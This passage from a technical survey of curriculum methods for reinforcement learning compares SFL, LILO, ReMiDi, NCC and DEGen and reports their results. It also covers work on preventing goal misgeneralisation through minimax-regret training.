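In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar average success over the 10,000 levels, but SFL was more robust on the worst of them than domain randomisation, PLR or ACCEL. The gap was larger with four robots on the same map, where SFL adds up the learnability for each robot. The regret-based methods failed to beat domain randomisation in that setting, and SFL significantly outperformed all of them. In this comparison, every method had the same number of policy updates, but an SFL run took about 38% longer than an ACCEL run.

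In MiniGrid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed tests, but SFL was significantly better on the worst random levels. When the mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60, the methods were nearly equal on the random levels too. The fourth domain, XLand-MiniGrid, has millions of tasks that combine a goal with rules about how objects interact. On these tasks, SFL beat PLR and domain randomisation, using the same computing time as PLR. The tasks SFL selected had far fewer rules than average throughout training.

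In JaxNav with one robot, Rutherford and colleagues also tested an oracle that followed SFL's procedure but chose only among solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, which is close to true regret. The oracle was the only method to match SFL on both the worst random levels and the hand-designed maps. Regret was therefore a good objective in this domain, and the other regret-based methods did worse because they estimated it poorly. PLR and ACCEL also improved when they used learnability as the score, which fits this explanation.

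The oracle is impractical because it requires knowing which levels are solvable. Without that knowledge, the same score performed poorly because it favoured impossible levels. A practical version gives a score of 0 to levels the student never solves and, among the rest, higher scores to levels with lower success rates. This version did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but performed poorly in XLand-MiniGrid, so the case for regret as an objective is weaker there.

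The exact shape of the learnability curve matters less than excluding levels the student always or never solves. When the researchers gave the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0% and 100%, the student did worse than with SFL but better than with any of the regret-based methods in both JaxNav and XLand-MiniGrid. Moving the peak of the curve from 50% to 60% gave the best result in JaxNav, and moving it to 99% gave a poor one.

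### Where SFL is hard to apply

SFL needs levels that end in clear success or failure, with no luck involved. Heating a building for a year, for instance, has no success rate. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return in such cases, and Monette and colleagues note that this equals p(1 − p) when the return is either 0 or 1. But the variance also includes differences caused by luck, so it has the same weakness as learnability on the coin-toss level.

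The extra simulation is quick only if the simulator is fast. In Jang and colleagues' building experiments, a trial of 3 million steps took 12 hours. At that pace, scoring 5,000 levels once with SFL's default settings would take about 40 hours.

SFL also depends on a random generator, as PLR does. But the score works with any source of levels, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses it to choose among its own levels.

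### A question as a level

Language models now learn to reason partly by reinforcement learning. The model receives a maths question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program awards 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) treated this as UED and adapted SFL to it. In the paper's revised version, *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a question is a level because it fixes the initial state, which is the text of the question, and the reward function, which checks for one particular answer. The transition function is the same for every question, because it only adds each new token to the text.

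Choosing a question therefore changes only p(θ). The model still generates the answers with its current weights, so they are on-policy. In supervised training on worked solutions, by contrast, choosing a question also fixes the answer the model learns from.

Many questions teach the model nothing at a given moment. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to each question and computes the advantage of each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. With eight answers, the chance of getting both kinds is

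1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls this chance "learnability" and gives it as 99.2% for p = 0.5 but only 33.7% for p = 0.05 or 0.95. The 2025 work found that on GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of maths questions, a large share of the questions in a given round had a success rate of 0% or 100%.

### What LILO gains

Foster and colleagues also prove a bound on how much one small update can help. For a policy-gradient method that subtracts the average reward, and under an assumption about which quantities are uncorrelated, the improvement in the expected reward J satisfies

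ΔJ ≈ β · ‖∇J‖² ≤ β · E‖Σ_t ∇_w log π_w(a_t | s_t)‖² · p(1 − p)

where β is the learning rate. A question with zero learnability can't improve the model at all, while high learnability only makes a large improvement possible. Asking the model to guess a coin toss that has already happened gives a success rate of 50% and nothing to learn. The bound also loses its dependence on learnability if the algorithm divides the advantages by their spread, as standard GRPO does.

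In the version of LILO used with PPO, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw four times as many questions as the batch needs.
2. Let the model write eight answers to each.
3. Keep the quarter of the questions with the highest p(1 − p).
4. Update the model on the answers it has just written to those questions.

LILO trains the model on the same answers it uses to choose questions. With rewards of 0 and 1, this reuse changes how much each question counts but not the average direction of its update, because the correct and wrong answers are still random samples of the model's correct and wrong answers to that question.

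Foster and colleagues trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. VinePPO is a version of PPO that estimates values by generating extra answers, and ORZ57K is a collection of 57,000 questions. The speed-up is the factor by which LILO cut the number of steps needed to match the ordinary method's best accuracy:

| Algorithm | Training questions | Speed-up in steps | Test accuracy without LILO | With LILO |
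|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 2.5 | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| PPO | GSM8K | 1.9 | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2 | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3 | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 1.5 | 35.5% | 37.1% |

The gains are small, and the results have no error bars because repeating the runs was too expensive. But the results were all in the same direction, and accuracy also rose slightly on two sets of harder questions that weren't used in training. Measured in time rather than steps, the speed-up for PPO falls from a factor of 2.5 to about 2, because a step took 280 seconds with LILO and 220 without. For VinePPO, the step times differed by only 2.5%.

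LILO didn't help the model generalise better. On GSM8K, accuracy on the training questions approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. Learnable questions also became scarce on GSM8K, and with VinePPO the researchers had to double the number of candidates. In a separate test on a model already trained extensively with reinforcement learning, LILO still found questions with high learnability, but training on them barely improved the results.

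In this setting, reusing SFL's buffer for several steps made the model overfit to the questions in it, whether the researchers refreshed the buffer every 50, 10 or even 5 steps. Making a new selection at every step solved the problem. GSM8K has only about 8,000 questions, while a maze generator can supply millions of levels, and even a small language model has far more capacity to memorise than a typical UED student.

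### Other ways to pick questions

Some later methods try to avoid generating the extra answers by predicting how hard a question is. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) explains why predicting the success rate p can mislead. Suppose the model always solves five questions and never solves five others, and a predictor can't tell the ten apart. Its prediction of 50% is correct on average, but none of the ten is learnable. Goldilocks therefore predicts the variability √(p(1 − p)) directly, which is zero for all ten.

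*DARE* (2026) is most likely to sample questions whose estimated failure rate d is 0.5. It still samples easier and harder questions with lower probability, so that the model is less likely to forget easy skills. The probability is proportional to (d(1 − d))^{κ/2}, where κ controls how sharply it peaks. With κ = 2, DARE samples in proportion to learnability.

Rewards can take values other than 0 and 1, for instance when a model also earns credit for the format of its answer. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers this case by relating the variance of the reward to the distance between the initial policy and the best one. The variance is exactly proportional to this distance if the rewards follow a normal distribution.

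### Generating new problems

All these methods choose from existing questions, so they run out of useful ones once the model has mastered the set. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzle generators instead. In Countdown, for example, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The generator's settings determine how many numbers the model gets, how large they can be and which operations are allowed. Each combination of settings is a level that can produce any number of problems.

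The method works much like ACCEL, with mutations that change one setting at a time and a few random levels mixed in. The model writes answers to new problems at every step, and GRPO updates it. The regret estimate for a problem is 1 minus the share of correct answers, or 0 if no answer is correct. The estimate is 0.875 for one correct answer out of eight and 0.5 for four out of eight, so it favours harder problems than learnability does.

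Faro and colleagues trained models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on the five tasks below, with four runs per method. The test levels did not appear in training.

| Task | Uniform sampling from a fixed set of levels | Best competing method | Frontier Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.2% | 44.7% | 50.9% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 39.5% | 41.1% | 45.2% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28.0% | 31.0% | 34.7% |
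| Dice probabilities | 31.9% | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Largest island in a grid | 45.3% | 52.0% | 73.7% |

The two largest gains came in runs of 500 steps instead of 200, where the other methods levelled off early. On the dice task, choosing more cleverly from a fixed set of levels hardly helped. PLR, with the same regret estimate, reached 31.2%, and a method that uses a learnability score reached 33.2%, both close to uniform sampling. Mutation produced most of Frontier Learning's gain. Removing it lowered the score to 33.5%, while removing the random levels lowered it to 62.5%. The approach works only for tasks with a generator whose settings can be varied, which excludes most questions that people write by hand.

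## What a minimax-regret agent is guaranteed, and where training stalls

Sampling for Learnability replaces regret because existing methods estimate it poorly, but even exact regret has drawbacks. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* summarises the theoretical guarantee that the student can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet PAIRED's conditions and training reaches a Nash equilibrium. Those conditions require a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, and no such policy exists if the student can't observe the information it needs. The usual training loop also doesn't ensure that training reaches an equilibrium. When the guarantee holds, it also protects against *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

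### Regret that no policy can remove

For example, a student might walk down a corridor that ends in a fork. The goal is on the left in one level and on the right in another, and the student can't see it in either. Finding the goal earns 1 and a wrong turn earns 0. If the student turns right with probability q, its regret is 1 − q when the goal is on the right and q when it is on the left. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 0.5, so no policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5, and the regret that remains is called *irreducible regret*.

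Now add an ordinary maze where the best possible return is 0.9 and the student currently gets 0.5. With practice, its regret of 0.4 could fall to zero:

| Level | Regret before practising the maze | Regret after practising it |
|---|---|---|
| Fork, goal on the left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fork, goal on the right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary maze | 0.4 | 0 |

The largest regret is 0.5 in both columns, so both policies are minimax-regret policies, although the second is clearly better. A regret-maximising teacher never offers the maze, because its regret of 0.4 is less than 0.5. If the student starts to favour the right-hand turn, its regret rises on the level where the goal is on the left, and the teacher picks that level until the student goes back to guessing.

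Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this *regret stagnation* in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Scoring levels by learnability wouldn't help, because the agent succeeds at the fork half the time, which gives the fork the highest possible score. SAMPLR corrects the student's beliefs about hidden parameters, but it assumes that the teacher's levels cover all the levels the agent will meet, and here they leave out the maze.

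### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues propose to fix the student's behaviour at the fork once it can't improve there, and then to minimise the worst regret on the remaining levels. Let π be the policy learned so far and Θ′ the set of levels that the teacher has used. As before, τ is what the student has observed and done so far, and T_π(Θ′) is the set of trajectories that can occur when π plays the levels in Θ′. In the *refined game*, the student must choose a policy of the form

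π′(a | τ) = π(a | τ) if τ is in T_π(Θ′), and any action probabilities otherwise

The first round is the ordinary minimax-regret game. After each round, the levels that the teacher plays at equilibrium are added to the set Θ′. In later rounds the teacher still maximises regret, but it may choose only levels outside Θ′. Once the rounds have covered every level, the result is a *Bayesian level-perfect* (BLP) minimax-regret policy.

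In the example, the first round locks in a 50:50 guess at the fork. In the second round, the teacher can offer only the maze. Because the maze looks different from the fork, the student can learn there, and the student's regret in the maze falls to zero.

Each round leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged, because the student behaves exactly as before on them. It can't increase the worst regret on the other levels either, because the student can always keep its old policy. A BLP policy is therefore still a minimax-regret policy. It is called "Bayesian" because, by a further theorem, it acts in every situation that can arise as if it held some belief about which level it is in and updated that belief by Bayes' rule.

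Because of the constraint, the student also has to guess on any useful level that begins with the same observations as the fork, even if another policy would do better there.

Applying minimax regret afresh at every point in an episode can lose the original guarantee. In an example from the paper, the agent sees a signal that identifies the level correctly 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which of two levels it is in. Following the signal earns $98 on average, against a best possible $100, so the regret is $2. But an agent that applies minimax regret afresh after seeing the signal ignores how likely each level now is. Either bet could be wrong, with a regret of $200, so the agent minimizes its worst-case regret by tossing a coin. This earns nothing on average, which gives a regret of $100 over the whole game.

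### How ReMiDi works

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) turns this definition into an algorithm:

1. Create a new teacher and a new policy.
2. Let the teacher pick a level. The student plays it with a combined policy, which keeps the old behaviour on trajectories that could have occurred with an earlier teacher and uses the new policy elsewhere.
3. If the episode could not have occurred with an earlier teacher, update the new policy and the new teacher. Otherwise, learn nothing from it.
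4. When the two reach equilibrium, store them and return to step 1. Stop when the teachers have covered all levels.

Beukman and colleagues tested an approximate version. It runs Robust PLR with a sequence of level buffers, four in the maze experiments, and moves to the next buffer after a fixed number of iterations instead of checking for equilibrium. A level can't enter the new buffer if the student's whole episode on that level matches one from an earlier buffer. A single policy network learns from the parts of an episode that differ from earlier ones. Old behaviour is only approximately preserved, because updating the shared weights can still alter it.

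### Tests with hidden goals

The experiments used exact regret for both ReMiDi and Robust PLR where possible, so that estimation errors couldn't explain the results. The simplest test has six levels with one decision each. One action earns 0.1, 0.7 or 1, depending on the level, and the other loses the same amount. When each level had its own observation, ordinary minimax-regret training reduced regret to zero on every level.

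The researchers then paired levels that had opposite correct actions and made the levels in each pair look alike. In the pair with rewards of 1 and −1, no policy can have a worst-case regret below 1. In each of the other two pairs, one level is worth 0.7 and the other 0.1, and the student could reduce its worst-case regret to 0.175 by choosing the action that suits the more valuable level 87.5% of the time. The ordinary teacher soon offered only the first pair, and the student never reached the optimum on the other two. ReMiDi reached the optimum on all three pairs.

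In another test, the student must pull the correct lever out of 64, and the teacher decides whether the student can see which one is correct. The reward is 1 or −1 if the answer is visible and ten times as much if it is hidden. Guessing a hidden answer gives a regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible answer can't exceed 2. When the answer was hidden, ReMiDi and Robust PLR both guessed correctly about once in 64 attempts. When it was visible, ReMiDi was always right, but Robust PLR failed, having almost never trained on such levels.

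Two maze experiments gave similar results. Half of the randomly generated levels were forks with a hidden goal in the first experiment, and mazes in which the student saw nothing in the second. In both, Robust PLR trained almost entirely on these levels, and ReMiDi solved more of the standard test mazes than Robust PLR did. Surprisingly, the Robust PLR students in the second experiment still solved many test mazes after training almost entirely blind.

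The last experiment used simulated robots. In some levels, the robot had to walk while the level distorted its movements. In others, it had to guess one hidden action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows average walking scores without distortion, over ten runs:

| Robot | Robust PLR | Minimax return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
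| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues deliberately built environments with high irreducible regret. They acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in most existing benchmarks. In many of these, one policy can do well on every level, and imperfect regret estimates also make a teacher less likely to keep choosing levels with irreducible regret. Stagnation could therefore become more common as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also has to determine whether an earlier teacher could have produced a given trajectory, which is easy in a deterministic simulator but otherwise requires a learned model.

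### An objective with a convergence proof

ReMiDi's theorems, like those for PAIRED and Robust PLR, describe only what holds at equilibrium. PAIRED's theory treats training as a game with a finite table of payoffs, but its algorithm adjusts the weights of neural networks. In the optimisation framework of Monette and colleagues, the student is still a neural network, while the teacher is just a list of probabilities y, one for each level in a buffer. The two play

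min_w max_y [ Σ_i y_i · s_i(w) + α · H(y) ]

where w stands for the student's weights, s_i(w) is its regret on level i, and H(y) is the entropy of the teacher's distribution. The first term rewards the teacher for choosing levels with high regret, and the second is an entropy bonus with weight α > 0.

For a given student, the teacher's best choice is to make y_i proportional to exp(s_i/α). If each of the two forks has a regret of 0.5, the maze has a regret of 0.4 and α is 0.1, the teacher plays each fork 42% of the time and the maze 16%. Without the entropy term, it would never play the maze. Adding the term would reduce the stagnation but not end it, because the forks still take up most of the training. Beukman and colleagues make the same point about entropy bonuses in general.

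The proof relies on the entropy term to make the objective *strongly concave* in y, so the teacher's problem has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. The peak also moves smoothly as the student changes. If the teacher's learning rate is much higher than the student's, the teacher stays close to its best response, and the student is in effect descending a single function, its regret against the teacher's best response. Existing optimisation results then show that, for any chosen ε > 0, the algorithm finds a policy at which the gradient of that function is smaller than ε. PAIRED has no such proof because its teacher is also a neural network, whose objective can have many peaks.

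The game must also be *zero-sum*, meaning that the teacher gains exactly what the student loses. Regret satisfies this because the best possible return on a level doesn't depend on the student. Learnability doesn't satisfy it, because the student's return and the teacher's score can both increase. For example, if the student's success rate on a level rises from 20% to 50%, the teacher's score rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

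### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a fixed, finite set of levels, episodes of limited length, and bounded states and rewards. The student must keep some randomness in its actions, and its network's output must change smoothly with the weights. The teacher must give every level at least a small probability ξ. Both players must use plain gradient steps, with REINFORCE for the student.

The conclusion is also weaker than a minimax-regret guarantee. A policy with a near-zero gradient may be only locally optimal, and its worst-case regret may be far above the lowest possible. The theorem shows only that training reaches such a policy at some point, not that it ends with one.

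The number of updates is at most of the order of

Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + 2ℓ³/(αε⁴)

where Δ is the gap in the objective between the initial policy and the optimal one, and ℓ measures how abruptly the gradients can change. When ε is small, halving it makes the bound about 16 times larger. ℓ is at least α/ξ. With 4,000 levels, ξ can't exceed 1/4,000, so ℓ is at least 200 for α = 0.05, and its cube is at least 8 million. The bound therefore shows that the method converges eventually, but gives no reason to expect this within a realistic training run.

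### Results in three environments

Monette and colleagues dropped many of these assumptions in their practical algorithm, NCC (nonconvex-concave), because keeping them lowered performance. NCC uses PPO with an adaptive optimiser, can replace low-scoring levels with new ones, and can use learnability as its score.

They also extended learnability to tasks without a clear success or failure. The new score multiplies the standard deviation of the returns on a level by a bell curve centred on the average return over all levels. The bell curve is necessary because in some environments the returns vary widely on levels where the student does very badly. A level whose average return is two standard deviations from the curve's centre scores about 14% as much as an equally variable level at the centre.

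The table compares NCC with earlier methods over ten runs.

| Environment | Score used by NCC | Result | Time per run, NCC | Time per run, SFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, 60 walls | Exact regret | Better on test mazes and much better on the worst solvable levels | 1 h 2 min | 28 min |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Learnability | Considerably higher success rate | 3 h 32 min | 9 h 17 min |
| Craftax | Extended learnability | Better than PLR, similar to SFL with the same score | 5 h 35 min | 4 h 29 min |

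The times for MiniGrid come from different hardware. The MiniGrid result is the only one here with a zero-sum score, and it agrees with Rutherford and colleagues' finding that regret can be a good objective if the teacher can measure it exactly. The largest improvement, in XLand-MiniGrid, appeared only with learnability, and the settings for that environment list an entropy weight of 0. That improvement therefore isn't evidence for the theorem, although learning the probabilities by gradient ascent may still be a good way to choose levels.

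### When the student stops being able to learn

Even if the teacher picks suitable levels, the student's network may lose its ability to learn from them. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* studies this in Kinetix, a simulator of varied physics tasks in three sizes. After 2 billion steps, students trained with PLR had higher returns than those trained on random levels, but their networks showed more warning signs: larger gradients, more similar internal representations of different situations, and value predictions that were worse at ranking situations by the return that followed.

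These problems generally grew with the size of the tasks. In the largest configuration, the network's weights grew fastest and the value function's ranking deteriorated most. PLR also kept prioritizing levels that the student rarely solved and that had low learnability. This looks like regret stagnation, but the cause may be different, because a better-trained network might have improved on those levels.

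The researchers therefore changed the student and kept the rule for choosing levels. They tried several known remedies and settled on two. *Weight clipping* keeps the network's weights within fixed limits. *HL-Gauss* makes the value function predict probabilities for a set of return ranges instead of a single number. This limits a problem with the usual squared error, where a target ten times further from the prediction produces a gradient ten times larger, so a few extreme targets can dominate an update.

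The combination improved results at all three task sizes for PLR, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability, though weight clipping alone did about as well on the largest tasks. On the smallest tasks, ordinary PLR students' return declined when training continued from 2 to 5 billion steps, while students trained with the combination kept improving.

In another test, the students trained on small tasks, then medium ones, then small ones again. Ordinary students lost much of what they had gained on medium tasks, and the stabilised ones kept more of it.

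Students trained on random levels benefited from the same changes, so adaptive curricula aren't the only cause of the problem. The evidence covers only Kinetix and PPO, and it doesn't establish that growing weights cause the decline. But it suggests that a comparison between teachers can partly reflect how much their students' networks deteriorate, especially in long runs.

### Learning the wrong goal

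A student can also become skilled at pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in later mazes, the first mouse will still navigate skilfully to the corner and find nothing. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, and pursuing it instead of the intended goal is called goal misgeneralisation.

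*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) divides levels by whether they reveal the difference between the proxy and the true goal. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a *C-distinguishing* level, some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best return for the true goal by more than C.

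Their first theorem concerns training for the highest average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share a of training levels is C-distinguishing, the rest are non-distinguishing, and training finds some policy within ε of the best average. If a is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy on every level. If a share b of deployment levels is C-distinguishing, a policy that does so loses more than b · C on average in deployment. For example, with a = ε = 0.01, b = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the mouse that runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

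Minimax regret excludes the running mouse because a policy's score depends on its worst level, however rare that level is. The mouse's regret is above 0.8 on some mazes, so a regret-maximising teacher would keep choosing those mazes until the mouse learned to look for cheese.

The second theorem makes this precise for students that can see the whole level. One policy can then be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. Conversely, any policy that is within ε of the best under every mixture is also within ε of that minimum. If the teacher only comes within δ of the highest regret, the bound rises to ε + δ.

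Hidden information weakens the bound by adding the *irreducible regret gap*, which is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable regret on the levels the agent will meet. If training includes the forks with hidden goals but the agent will meet only ordinary mazes, the gap is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A minimax-regret policy could lose up to 0.5 in those mazes, which is the stagnation problem again. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest addressing this with a refinement like the one behind ReMiDi.

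### Mice, cheese and keys

Experiments tested the theory in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only the chests earn rewards. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good habit. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting them all wastes time.

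The share of distinguishing levels in the random generator ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with shares of 0% and 100% included for comparison. Robust PLR and ACCEL used one of two regret estimates. The practical one resembles MaxMC but uses the student's latest average return instead of its value predictions. The other also replaces the student's highest past return with the true optimum, which a search algorithm computes for each level.

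Domain randomisation failed unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the levels in the corner and key worlds, or about 1% in the dish world. When it failed, the students still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing levels, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly with 1% distinguishing levels. ACCEL with the true optimum generalised correctly in all three worlds whenever there were any distinguishing levels.

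The difference between Robust PLR and ACCEL depends on how many rare levels the teacher can find. The corner experiment trained on 200 million steps, in batches of 256 levels with 128 steps per level. Robust PLR screened about two batches of new levels for every batch it trained on, or roughly 3 million levels in total. If 1 in 100,000 levels were distinguishing, only about 30 of those 3 million would be. ACCEL can make altered copies of the ones it finds, which fill the buffer much faster.

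In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers let edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. A designer who knows which features to vary can therefore help a lot, but a designer who hasn't foreseen the proxy may not know which ones to choose.

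With the practical regret estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the key world. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so a student that hasn't learned the right strategy rarely gets a high return there by chance. Its highest past return is then far below the true optimum, so the estimated regret is too small. ACCEL's edits amplified the effect of this error by filling the buffer with copies of the wrong levels.

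Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that the approach should improve as AI systems become more capable, because the teacher will be better at finding rare levels with high regret. This assumes that the simulator can produce those levels and that the reward is correct in them. The second assumption is hard to meet, because designers are most likely to make mistakes in situations they didn't foresee. If the reward is wrong there, a regret-maximising teacher could reinforce the mistake by choosing those levels more often.

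## DEGen, which builds the level while the student explores it

A regret-maximising teacher can correct a student's rare mistakes only if it finds the levels that expose them. PLR and ACCEL search for these levels through random generation or random edits, and have usually done better than teachers that learn to build levels, such as PAIRED. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues return to a learned teacher because random search becomes less effective as levels get larger. Their method, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), fills in each level as the student explores it. They combine it with a new regret estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), which accounts for much of the improvement on small mazes.

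### Mazes where the key rarely matters

The main test uses the key-and-door mazes described earlier, where the student earns a reward only for reaching the goal. In most random mazes the door isn't in the way, so the student doesn't need the key.

The other mazes are rare, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each cell is a wall with probability 1/4 and the goal is away from the edge. The student needs the key if three of the goal's four neighbours are walls and the fourth is the door. This happens in about one maze in 2,700 on a 13 × 13 grid and one in 7,100 on a 21 × 21 grid. The door can block the route in other ways, but it usually has to be in one particular cell, so those mazes also become rarer as the grid grows.

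### Rewarding the teacher during the episode

PAIRED's teacher finishes a level before play begins and gets a single reward for it, but many of its choices don't affect that reward. For example, a student that sees a 5 × 5 patch in front of it and walks five cells straight to the goal sees at most 50 of the 169 cells in a 13 × 13 maze. The teacher's choices about the other cells only add noise to its learning.

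DEGen builds only what the student sees:

1. The algorithm puts the student at a random position in a grid whose cells have no content yet.
2. The teacher observes the same 5 × 5 patch as the student, plus a map of which cells are still undecided. It fills them one at a time, choosing a cell and then its content: wall, empty space, goal, key or door. A maze can have only one goal, one key and one door.
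3. Once the patch is complete, the student takes a step.
4. If this brings new cells into view, the teacher fills those too, and the episode continues.
5. PPO updates both networks. Each has a memory, so the teacher can take into account what it has already built.

Most regret estimates are an average (1/T) Σ_t G_t over the T steps of the student's episode, where G_t depends on the estimate. DEGen divides this sum among the teacher's actions. If a teacher action comes just before student step a, and the next teacher action comes just before step b, its reward is

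r = (1/T) · (G_a + G_{a+1} + … + G_{b−1})

Suppose an episode lasts 10 steps and new cells come into view before steps 4 and 7. The teacher then receives a reward of (G₄ + G₅ + G₆)/10 for the first group of cells. This reward goes to the last cell in the group, and PPO's advantage estimates spread some of the credit to the earlier ones. The rewards add up to the level's score, so the teacher has the same objective but gets more precise feedback.

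The student's partly random movements also make the levels more varied. Mead and colleagues penalise the teacher for departing from a fixed distribution of 48.5% walls, 48.5% empty cells and 1% for each of the three special objects. An ordinary entropy bonus would push the teacher towards using all five kinds of content equally often, although a maze needs only one goal.

Building the level during play also lets the teacher react to the student. At a fork, it could leave the goal out of whichever branch the student enters first. If the maze were fixed in advance, a student choosing between the two branches at random would pick the right one half the time.

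### Deriving Maximised Negative Advantage

A learned teacher also needs a score that rewards hard levels. Positive value loss and MaxMC can undervalue them, because both are high mainly after the student has done well.

MNA starts from a lower bound on the best possible return. Suppose the environment is deterministic and V is the true value function of the current policy. A policy could repeat the student's first k actions, reach the same state s_k and then behave as the student normally does. From step t, this would return

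R_t^(k) = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1} r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k})

The best policy does at least as well as the largest of these values, so for an episode of T steps

regret ≥ max(R_0^(0), …, R_0^(T)) − V(s_0)

In practice, V is a network's estimate. The maximum tends to pick out its overestimates, and a longer episode gives it more chances to do so. MNA therefore also looks at shorter stretches of n steps. It replaces V(s_0) with the n-step return, which relies less on the value network but is noisier:

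G_t^(n) = max(R_t^(0), …, R_t^(n)) − R_t^(n)

The n-step advantage is R_t^(n) − V(s_t). G_t^(n) is its negative, with V(s_t) replaced by the maximum, which explains the name. A weighted average then combines all values of n:

G_t = (1 − λ) · Σ_n λ^n G_t^(n)

The last step averages G_t over the episode and sets the result to zero if the student has never solved the level. Without this rule, an impossible level could score highly because the value network wrongly predicted success.

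Consider an episode compressed into three steps, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The student starts with a value estimate of 0.6. It sees the goal, and the estimate rises to 0.8. Then it finds that a locked door blocks the way, and the estimate falls to 0.2. It eventually fetches the key and reaches the goal for a reward of 0.5. From the first step, the calculation is:

| n | R_0^(n) | Largest value so far | G_0^(n) | Weight |
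|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.125 |
| 3 or more | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.125 |

This gives G_0 ≈ 0.11. The same calculation gives 0.23 for the second step and 0 for the third, so MNA is about 0.11. For comparison, take an open maze where the value estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.8, and the student earns 0.9. If each result is the student's best so far on that level, the scores are:

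| Maze | MNA | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door in the way | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Open route | 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Only MNA ranks the locked-door maze higher, but it depends on the value network predicting a higher return than the student achieves. If the network correctly predicts a poor return of 0.1 throughout, MNA is 0, even if a better policy could earn 0.9. MNA can also be positive when the true regret is zero. If a coin toss decides the outcome and the value estimate is 0.5, a loss scores 0.25 and a win scores 0, so the average is positive.

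### Results on small and large mazes

Mead and colleagues ran each method eight times and tested the students on eight hand-designed mazes. In the key versions, the student had to unlock the door to reach the goal. The researchers kept the test mazes the same when they trained students on larger grids. The table shows average success rates by type of training maze:

| Method | No key, 13 × 13 | Key, 13 × 13 | Key, 17 × 17 | Key, 21 × 21 |
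|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | – | – |
| Sampling for Learnability | 88% | 68% | – | – |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | – | – |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | – | – |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | – | – |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | – | – |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 57% | 31% |
| Learned teacher, whole level first, MNA | 34% | 8% | – | – |
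| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% |

On 13 × 13 grids, DEGen led the best replay method by only 3 or 4 points, and DEGen's standard errors were 2 or 3 points. At 17 × 17, it was level with PLR, though PLR did much better on one of the eight test mazes (69% against 23%). DEGen had a clear advantage only at 21 × 21, where it solved almost twice as many mazes as PLR. Students on the two larger grids had half as many policy updates as those on 13 × 13 grids, so grid size alone may not explain the drop in performance.

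### How much comes from the score and how much from the generator

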